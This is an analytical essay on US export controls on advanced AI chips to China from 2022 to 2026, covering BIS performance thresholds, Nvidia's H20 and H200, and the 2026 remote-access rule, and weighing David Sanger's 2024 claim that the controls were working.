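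- A chip needs a licence if it scores 4,800 or more, or if it scores at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.
- A chip below those limits falls under a lighter control if it scores at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. The exporter can notify BIS and wait 25 days for any objection.

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall outside both. The chip performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. Multiplying 296 by 8 gives 2,368, which is 32 points below 2,400. Because this is still above 1,600, the density also matters. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) puts the density at 2.9, below the limit of 3.2.

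| Chip | Link speed (GB/s) | Total processing performance | Performance density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Free | Licence |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Free | Free |

The low density comes partly from disabled processor blocks. Wccftech reports that the H20 has 78 working blocks out of the 144 on the full design. BIS counts the whole area of the chip, including disabled blocks, so switching blocks off reduces the score without reducing the area.

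*Nvidia's New China AI Chips*, by the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, describes Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line". It also found that one of the new chips, evidently the H20, would run language models over 20 per cent faster than the H100, even though the H100 scores nearly seven times as high. The H20 can be faster because a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each word, and it often spends more time waiting for them than calculating. The H20 reads 4 terabytes a second, against about 3.35 for the H100.

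The October 2023 rule was therefore much better at limiting the training of models than their use. BIS measured calculation and ignored memory.

BIS had found Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. The rule also required licences for exports of the most powerful chips to several dozen more countries, and for sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated.

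### December 2024: memory and more machines

On 2 December 2024, seven weeks before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked beside a processor so that data has a short way to travel. The law firm Thompson Hine calls it critical for training and running AI models at scale. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted this memory even when a foreign company made it, if American technology was involved. This mattered because South Korean companies make most of it.

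This mainly hurt Chinese designers who needed memory for their own AI chips. Nvidia could still sell the H20 with its memory already attached.

The package also covered 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, and added 140 organisations, most of them Chinese, to the Entity List, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). Some requirements took effect only on 31 December, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Semiconductor Production* (2024).

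BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule to foreign chipmaking machinery, which it had left out in 2022. It exempted exports from Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls, and from about thirty other countries, including Germany, France and Britain. The United States still relied on the January 2023 understanding for Dutch and Japanese machines, but suppliers in some other places, such as South Korea and Taiwan, were now subject to American law.

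### Sanger's verdict in *New Cold Wars*

Sanger published *New Cold Wars*, written with Mary K. Brooks, in April 2024, between the two expansions. The book criticises much of Biden's foreign policy, above all the withdrawal from Afghanistan. But on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *America's New Cold Wars, With David Sanger*, he told the host, James Lindsay, that he was "most complimentary of" the decision to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China.

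Sanger's evidence was Xi Jinping's reaction. He said Xi spent about an hour complaining about the controls when he met Biden in November 2023, so the United States had "finally actually found a sanction that works, or at least is effective". Sanger did not give a source for the hour. The complaint is good evidence that the controls bothered Xi, but weak evidence of whether they were slowing China's chipmakers, and the Mate 60 Pro had appeared less than three months earlier.

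Sanger made two slips in the same answer. He said the meeting was in Riverside, but it took place in Woodside, near San Francisco. He also described the restricted chips as "three nanometer circuitry and below". The restrictions on factories begin well above that size, and the limits on AI chips depend on performance, regardless of the manufacturing process. The second slip matters more because, if the rules began at three nanometres, SMIC's 7-nanometre chip would not have been a failure of the policy.

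His praise is more surprising because he has little faith in sanctions. He told Bergen in the Audible interview that presidents choose them to avoid both war and inaction, even when they are "minimally effective". The chip controls may be a different kind of measure. Most sanctions try to change a government's behaviour, whereas these try to deny China a capability and can succeed even if Xi doesn't change his policies.

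Sanger still thought the controls would fail without factories at home. He told Bergen that a government that only cuts China off has not "accomplished anything". He told Lindsay that, on the administration's own projections, by 2030 the United States would make 20 per cent of the chips it needs most, even if every programme went perfectly. He wanted more urgency. In PBS's *David Sanger on "New Cold Wars" and the Return of Superpower Conflict* (2024), he defended the chip controls as a way to give the country time to catch up, but dismissed Biden's proposed steel tariffs as election-year protectionism.

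This case largely omitted the arms control argument of 2023. Sanger welcomed the new talks with China on AI safety, but he thought the two governments were talking mainly because of China's economic troubles, not the chip controls.

Sanger accepted that the controls would push China to develop its own technology. "Yes, absolutely," he told Lindsay, adding that they were the only way to gain a little time. Fuller's figures suggest that the push began before the October 2022 rules. Chinese suppliers sold 8.5 per cent of the deposition machines, which lay down thin films of material, that Chinese factories bought in 2020. Their share rose to 25 per cent in the first ten months of 2022, almost all of which preceded the rules. Most of the gains were in equipment for older chips, and Chinese firms had sold no lithography equipment commercially.

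Sanger also told Lindsay that the administration had not "bought as much time" as it thought. He did not estimate how much time it had gained or how much it thought it had. The Mate 60 Pro supports his view. So does a comment from Burn Lin, a former TSMC vice-president, who said in October 2023 that SMIC should be able to reach 5 nanometres with the machines it already had, according to CSIS. Fuller thought that strict licensing and worn-out machines could eventually push SMIC back to 14 nanometres. The length of the delay therefore still depended a good deal on enforcement, which Sanger hardly discussed in these interviews.

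His interviewers did not press him on any of this. Lindsay, who had read the book, agreed with critics who called it "cinematic" and "exceptional", but he was praising the book as a whole. Bergen said that before reading it he had never understood how vital the Netherlands was to making advanced chips.

### Taiwan's protection

Sanger worried about lost time chiefly because of Taiwan. He told Bergen that TSMC makes 90 to 95 per cent of the most advanced chips and that China needs the company too. A war that stopped its factories would hurt China as well as the United States. In GZERO Media's *Taiwan's secret shield against Chinese invasion*, he calls the chips "the greatest defense we have against Taiwan being invaded". But he told Lindsay that once China can make them itself, the disincentives to invade "get eroded away pretty quickly". He thought China was still a few years from being able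 to do so.

Controls on chipmaking machines fit this argument well because they postpone that day. Controls on finished chips fit it badly because they stop TSMC from supplying Chinese customers with its most powerful processors, so China has less to lose if the factories close. The policy Sanger praised therefore both preserves and weakens the protection, some of which remained after October 2022 because TSMC could still make many other chips for China.

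New American factories have a similar drawback, since the United States may be less willing to defend Taiwan if it needs the island less. GZERO Media raised this point in its report on a later interview with Sanger. He wanted the factories anyway, and said they mattered much more to America's long-term security than aircraft carriers.

The argument is also hard to reconcile with the rest of *New Cold Wars*. Sanger's main criticism of American leaders is that they spent thirty years believing China would never risk its export markets, or Russia its oil and gas revenue, for political aims. Expecting China to spare Taiwan because it needs TSMC relies on similar reasoning. Sanger doubted that China would attack while it still needed the company, but told Lindsay, "I become less confident of that as time goes on."

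## 2025 and 2026: whether the controls bought time

Donald Trump inherited Biden's controls when he returned to office in January 2025. Over the next two years his administration tightened them, relaxed them a good deal, and then tightened them again.

### From the H20 to overseas data centres

In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fit under the October 2023 limits, but it reversed the decision in July. Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, said the administration wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's U-Turn on Nvidia Spurs Talk of Grand Bargain With China* (2025). In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their China sales in exchange for licences. Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth, told Fortune (2025) that the deal was "ruinous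 for a functioning export control regime" because political whim was replacing any calculation about Chinese military power.

A much bigger change came in December 2025, when Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25 per cent surcharge (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China*, 2025). The H200 has the same processor as the H100, with more memory. It scores about 15,800 on the BIS measure of total processing performance, nearly seven times the H20's score and more than three times the limit of 4,800. In January 2026 BIS eased its licence reviews to match, judging applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming refusal.

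By late November the Commerce Department had approved the sale of about 880,000 of the less advanced American chips, including H200s and AMD's similar MI325X, to Chinese buyers. The figure comes from records that a House committee released, according to the Associated Press's *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). The Pentagon has linked some of the buyers to the Chinese military.

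Soon after the US approved exports of Nvidia's H200 to China, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said China was rejecting the chip in favour of its own, according to Transport Topics' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*. Dawn's *Trump returns from China with stability and a stalemate* reported that Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing in May 2026 brought no breakthrough on the chip.

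Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres in other countries. In its last days the Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive", according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). It put little in the rule's place for eighteen months. Caputo and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 11 November that Lutnick was again stalling new chip curbs, although Trump had approved action three times.

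That week Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his links to a former executive of Megaspeed. American authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, sent Nvidia chips to Chinese companies. The company says its business is lawful. Huang had been the most influential opponent of the controls, and members of both parties in Congress used his resignation to demand stricter ones.

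BIS filed a new rule on 16 November that took effect three days later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. BIS defines "significant" as more than 12 million points of total processing performance, added up across linked data centres.

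Based on each chip's score, the threshold equals about 760 H200s, or 2,400 of the older A100s. The clusters that train leading models are much larger, with tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. But the sixteen H100s that one Chinese military laboratory wanted in 2025 are far below the threshold, so the threshold itself would not stop a rental of that size.

BIS considers smuggling through Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand a risk, so the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to these countries, unless the buyer is American-owned. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

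Huang returned to his post with Trump's help about two weeks after leaving it. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require some AI data centres outside the United States to use a tool that verifies where their chips are.

### Sanger and the summits

Searches under Sanger's name turned up no article or interview from 2025 or 2026 on the H20, the H200 or the November rule, though one may exist.

The Times published a long article on 15 November about Huang's influence on Trump's view of competition with China. Political Wire's *Nvidia Fallout Looms Over Trump-Xi Meeting* (2026) quotes it without naming its reporters, so Sanger's authorship is unconfirmed. Another reporter, Tripp Mickle, wrote at least one of the paper's main articles on the subject, the July 2025 account of how Huang persuaded Trump to sell chips to China, according to a letter to Lutnick on the Senate Banking Committee website.

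Sanger judged in 2024 that the chip controls were working, citing the hour Xi spent complaining to Biden at their November 2023 summit. At the May 2026 summit, according to the Atlantic Council, the Chinese side reportedly did not raise the controls at all, which by Sanger's test means they had stopped hurting China.

An Atlantic Council analyst has a different explanation. He or she thinks Beijing tolerated the existing restrictions partly because it expected no sudden escalation, and that it would accept "short-term pain" in the hope of later depending less on American chips. The events of November fit this fairly well. When BIS escalated, China's Commerce Ministry objected within days that the rule violated understandings between the two leaders, and threatened countermeasures.

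The ministry then held back, and on 24 November it extended the suspension of its ban on selling the United States gallium and other minerals used in chips and weapons, The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reported. China had imposed the ban in December 2024 to retaliate for Biden's expanding chip controls. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thought Trump's public support for Huang had reassured Beijing. So whether Xi complains probably depends as much on what he hopes to get from Washington as on the damage to Chinese companies.

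### How far behind Chinese chips are

Trump cleared the H200 after concluding that Huawei already offered AI systems of comparable performance, according to an unnamed source in Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025). Huawei's individual chips, however, were not comparable. *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins, 2025) puts the H200 about 30 per cent ahead of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip at the time. Huawei did not expect to match the H200 until late 2027, more than three and a half years after Nvidia released it in March 2024. Nvidia has since brought out a better generation.

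The claim is more plausible for whole systems, because Huawei can wire a larger number of weaker chips together. This takes more electricity, which China has in abundance, but also more chips, which Huawei is short of.

Manufacturing explains much of the difference. TSMC began making 7-nanometre chips in volume in 2018, five years before SMIC's 7-nanometre processor appeared in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro. By the end of 2025 TSMC was making 2-nanometre chips, which put it two or three generations ahead of SMIC.

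The gap in volume is larger still. Phillips-Robins, then at the Carnegie Endowment, cites public estimates that American firms would produce at least twenty times as many AI chips as Chinese ones in 2025, and at least fifty times as many in 2026, after adjusting for performance. Yang, in *Lawmakers Probe Trump Approval of Nvidia AI Chips Sales to China*, quotes another forecast, which compares Huawei with Nvidia alone and deliberately assumes very high production at Huawei:

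| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei AI chips | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's | 5% | 4% | 2% |

The figures for 2026 are forecasts. In the table, Huawei's output rises fivefold in two years while its share falls by more than half. For both to be true, Nvidia's output of computing power would have to grow about twelvefold, even if Huawei's chips got no better. American controls may explain why Huawei cannot make more than 4 million chips, but they do not explain Nvidia's growth.

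Imports could change this balance quickly. If all 880,000 approved chips were as powerful as the H200 and reached China, they would equal about 1.1 million of Huawei's 910Cs, more than half of the generous forecast for Huawei's output in 2026. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated that China would buy over 2 million H200s in a year if there were no limit. Phillips-Robins cites its estimate that the American lead in installed computing power would then shrink from more than tenfold to between 1.2-fold and fivefold.

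### What Chinese models can show about the controls

Phillips-Robins notes that Chinese developers have built powerful AI models and gained market share without easy access to American chips. How far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones may not be a good measure of what the controls achieved.

But any such gap depends partly on Chinese companies' use of foreign chips. They stockpiled Nvidia processors before the October 2023 rule, bought smuggled ones, and rented others in countries such as Malaysia. The Institute for Progress had forecast that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent, according to The Straits Times. Because the controls leaked, the models are weak evidence of what Chinese companies could do with Chinese chips alone.

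Nobody knows, either, how the companies would have done without any controls. The controls delayed them by the whole gap between them and the Americans if they would otherwise have caught up, by more if they would have taken the lead, and not at all if they would have been just as far behind.

A chip shortage may also hurt developers in ways that a comparison of the best models does not show. Companies need computing power to test new methods and serve customers, as well as to train their best models. Phillips-Robins notes that OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for research. He also reports that Chinese developers consistently name the lack of AI chips as their main constraint. They have some incentive to say this because they want to buy more chips, but the complaint is consistent with the production figures.

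### The dispute over the controls' effect

Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, thinks the controls work where the government enforces them. He criticized the H200 decision as "a transformational moment for U.S. technology policy". The forecast that Yang quotes comes with the same argument, that Huawei's small output is "evidence that the controls are working". Shaoyu Yuan of New York University also thinks the controls slowed Chinese companies, according to Associated Press' *The Nvidia scandal is heightening America's AI rivalry with China* (2026).

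Huawei's low output is good evidence that the controls on chipmaking machines and memory work, since they limit what Chinese factories can make, but much weaker evidence for the ban on selling finished chips, which if anything sends Huawei more customers. The case for that ban depends on whether it reduces China's total supply of computing power, and smuggling and renting have made up part of the shortfall. This year, prosecutors charged three people connected to a California company with conspiring to smuggle servers worth billions of dollars.

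Supporters of McGuire's position can explain away such cases a little too easily by blaming any failure on poor enforcement. The November rule may provide a fairer test, if BIS enforces it.

Kilcrease, who had warned in 2023 about Dutch and Japanese competitors, argued in July 2025 that the controls need allies' support and upkeep. During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated their controls on the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, but in the early 1980s a Japanese and a Norwegian company still sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers.

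The record since 2022 supports Kilcrease's point about upkeep. BIS took about a year to restrict the A800. It knew by October 2023 that Chinese companies were using data centres abroad, but took three more years to write a rule directly targeting that practice.

Allies have become harder to persuade. Phillips-Robins points out that Washington asked Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan to accept losses, arguing that the restrictions were vital to everyone's security, and then began selling China advanced chips itself. Current rules block sales of immersion lithography machines to only some Chinese companies. He would like the Dutch to stop all such sales to China, but he expects them to be sceptical. The Senate's version of this year's defence bill would compel allies to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers. That might work, since so many foreign machines depend on American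 technology, but it would give allies another reason to remove that technology.

Nvidia argues that the controls hasten the result they are meant to prevent. Huang says that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad", while sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying this, as Huang values the Chinese market at $50 billion. Chinese experts quoted in *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), from the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, also say that American pressure could speed up the move to domestic chips. Rhodium Group, a research firm that does not sell chips, gives the argument more weight. Its *Back to the Future* concludes that Biden's controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance.

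The usual reply is that China had chosen self-reliance long before the controls. Phillips-Robins adds that Beijing can make companies keep buying from Huawei and use foreign chips only to meet the remaining demand, in which case Nvidia's sales would add to China's computing power without depriving its chipmakers of business. China's lack of enthusiasm for the H200 supports his view. Rhodium Group blames the controls for speeding up the push for self-reliance, but it also doubts that renewed sales would keep China dependent on American chips. The controls may have made China more determined, and lifting them may not undo that.

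Of these positions, Sanger most clearly anticipated the last. In 2024 he readily agreed that the controls would push China to develop its own technology, but thought the time they gained made them worthwhile. His view only partly matched Kilcrease's, since he valued the diplomacy with the Dutch but said little about enforcement or loopholes. Like McGuire, he thought the controls were effective, but he based this on weaker evidence, Xi's complaint. In his remarks that year, he did not consider that an American president might sell China the chips while it was still years behind. Jake Sullivan, who had helped design the controls, told the Times in December 2025 that Trump was "literally handing away our advantage".
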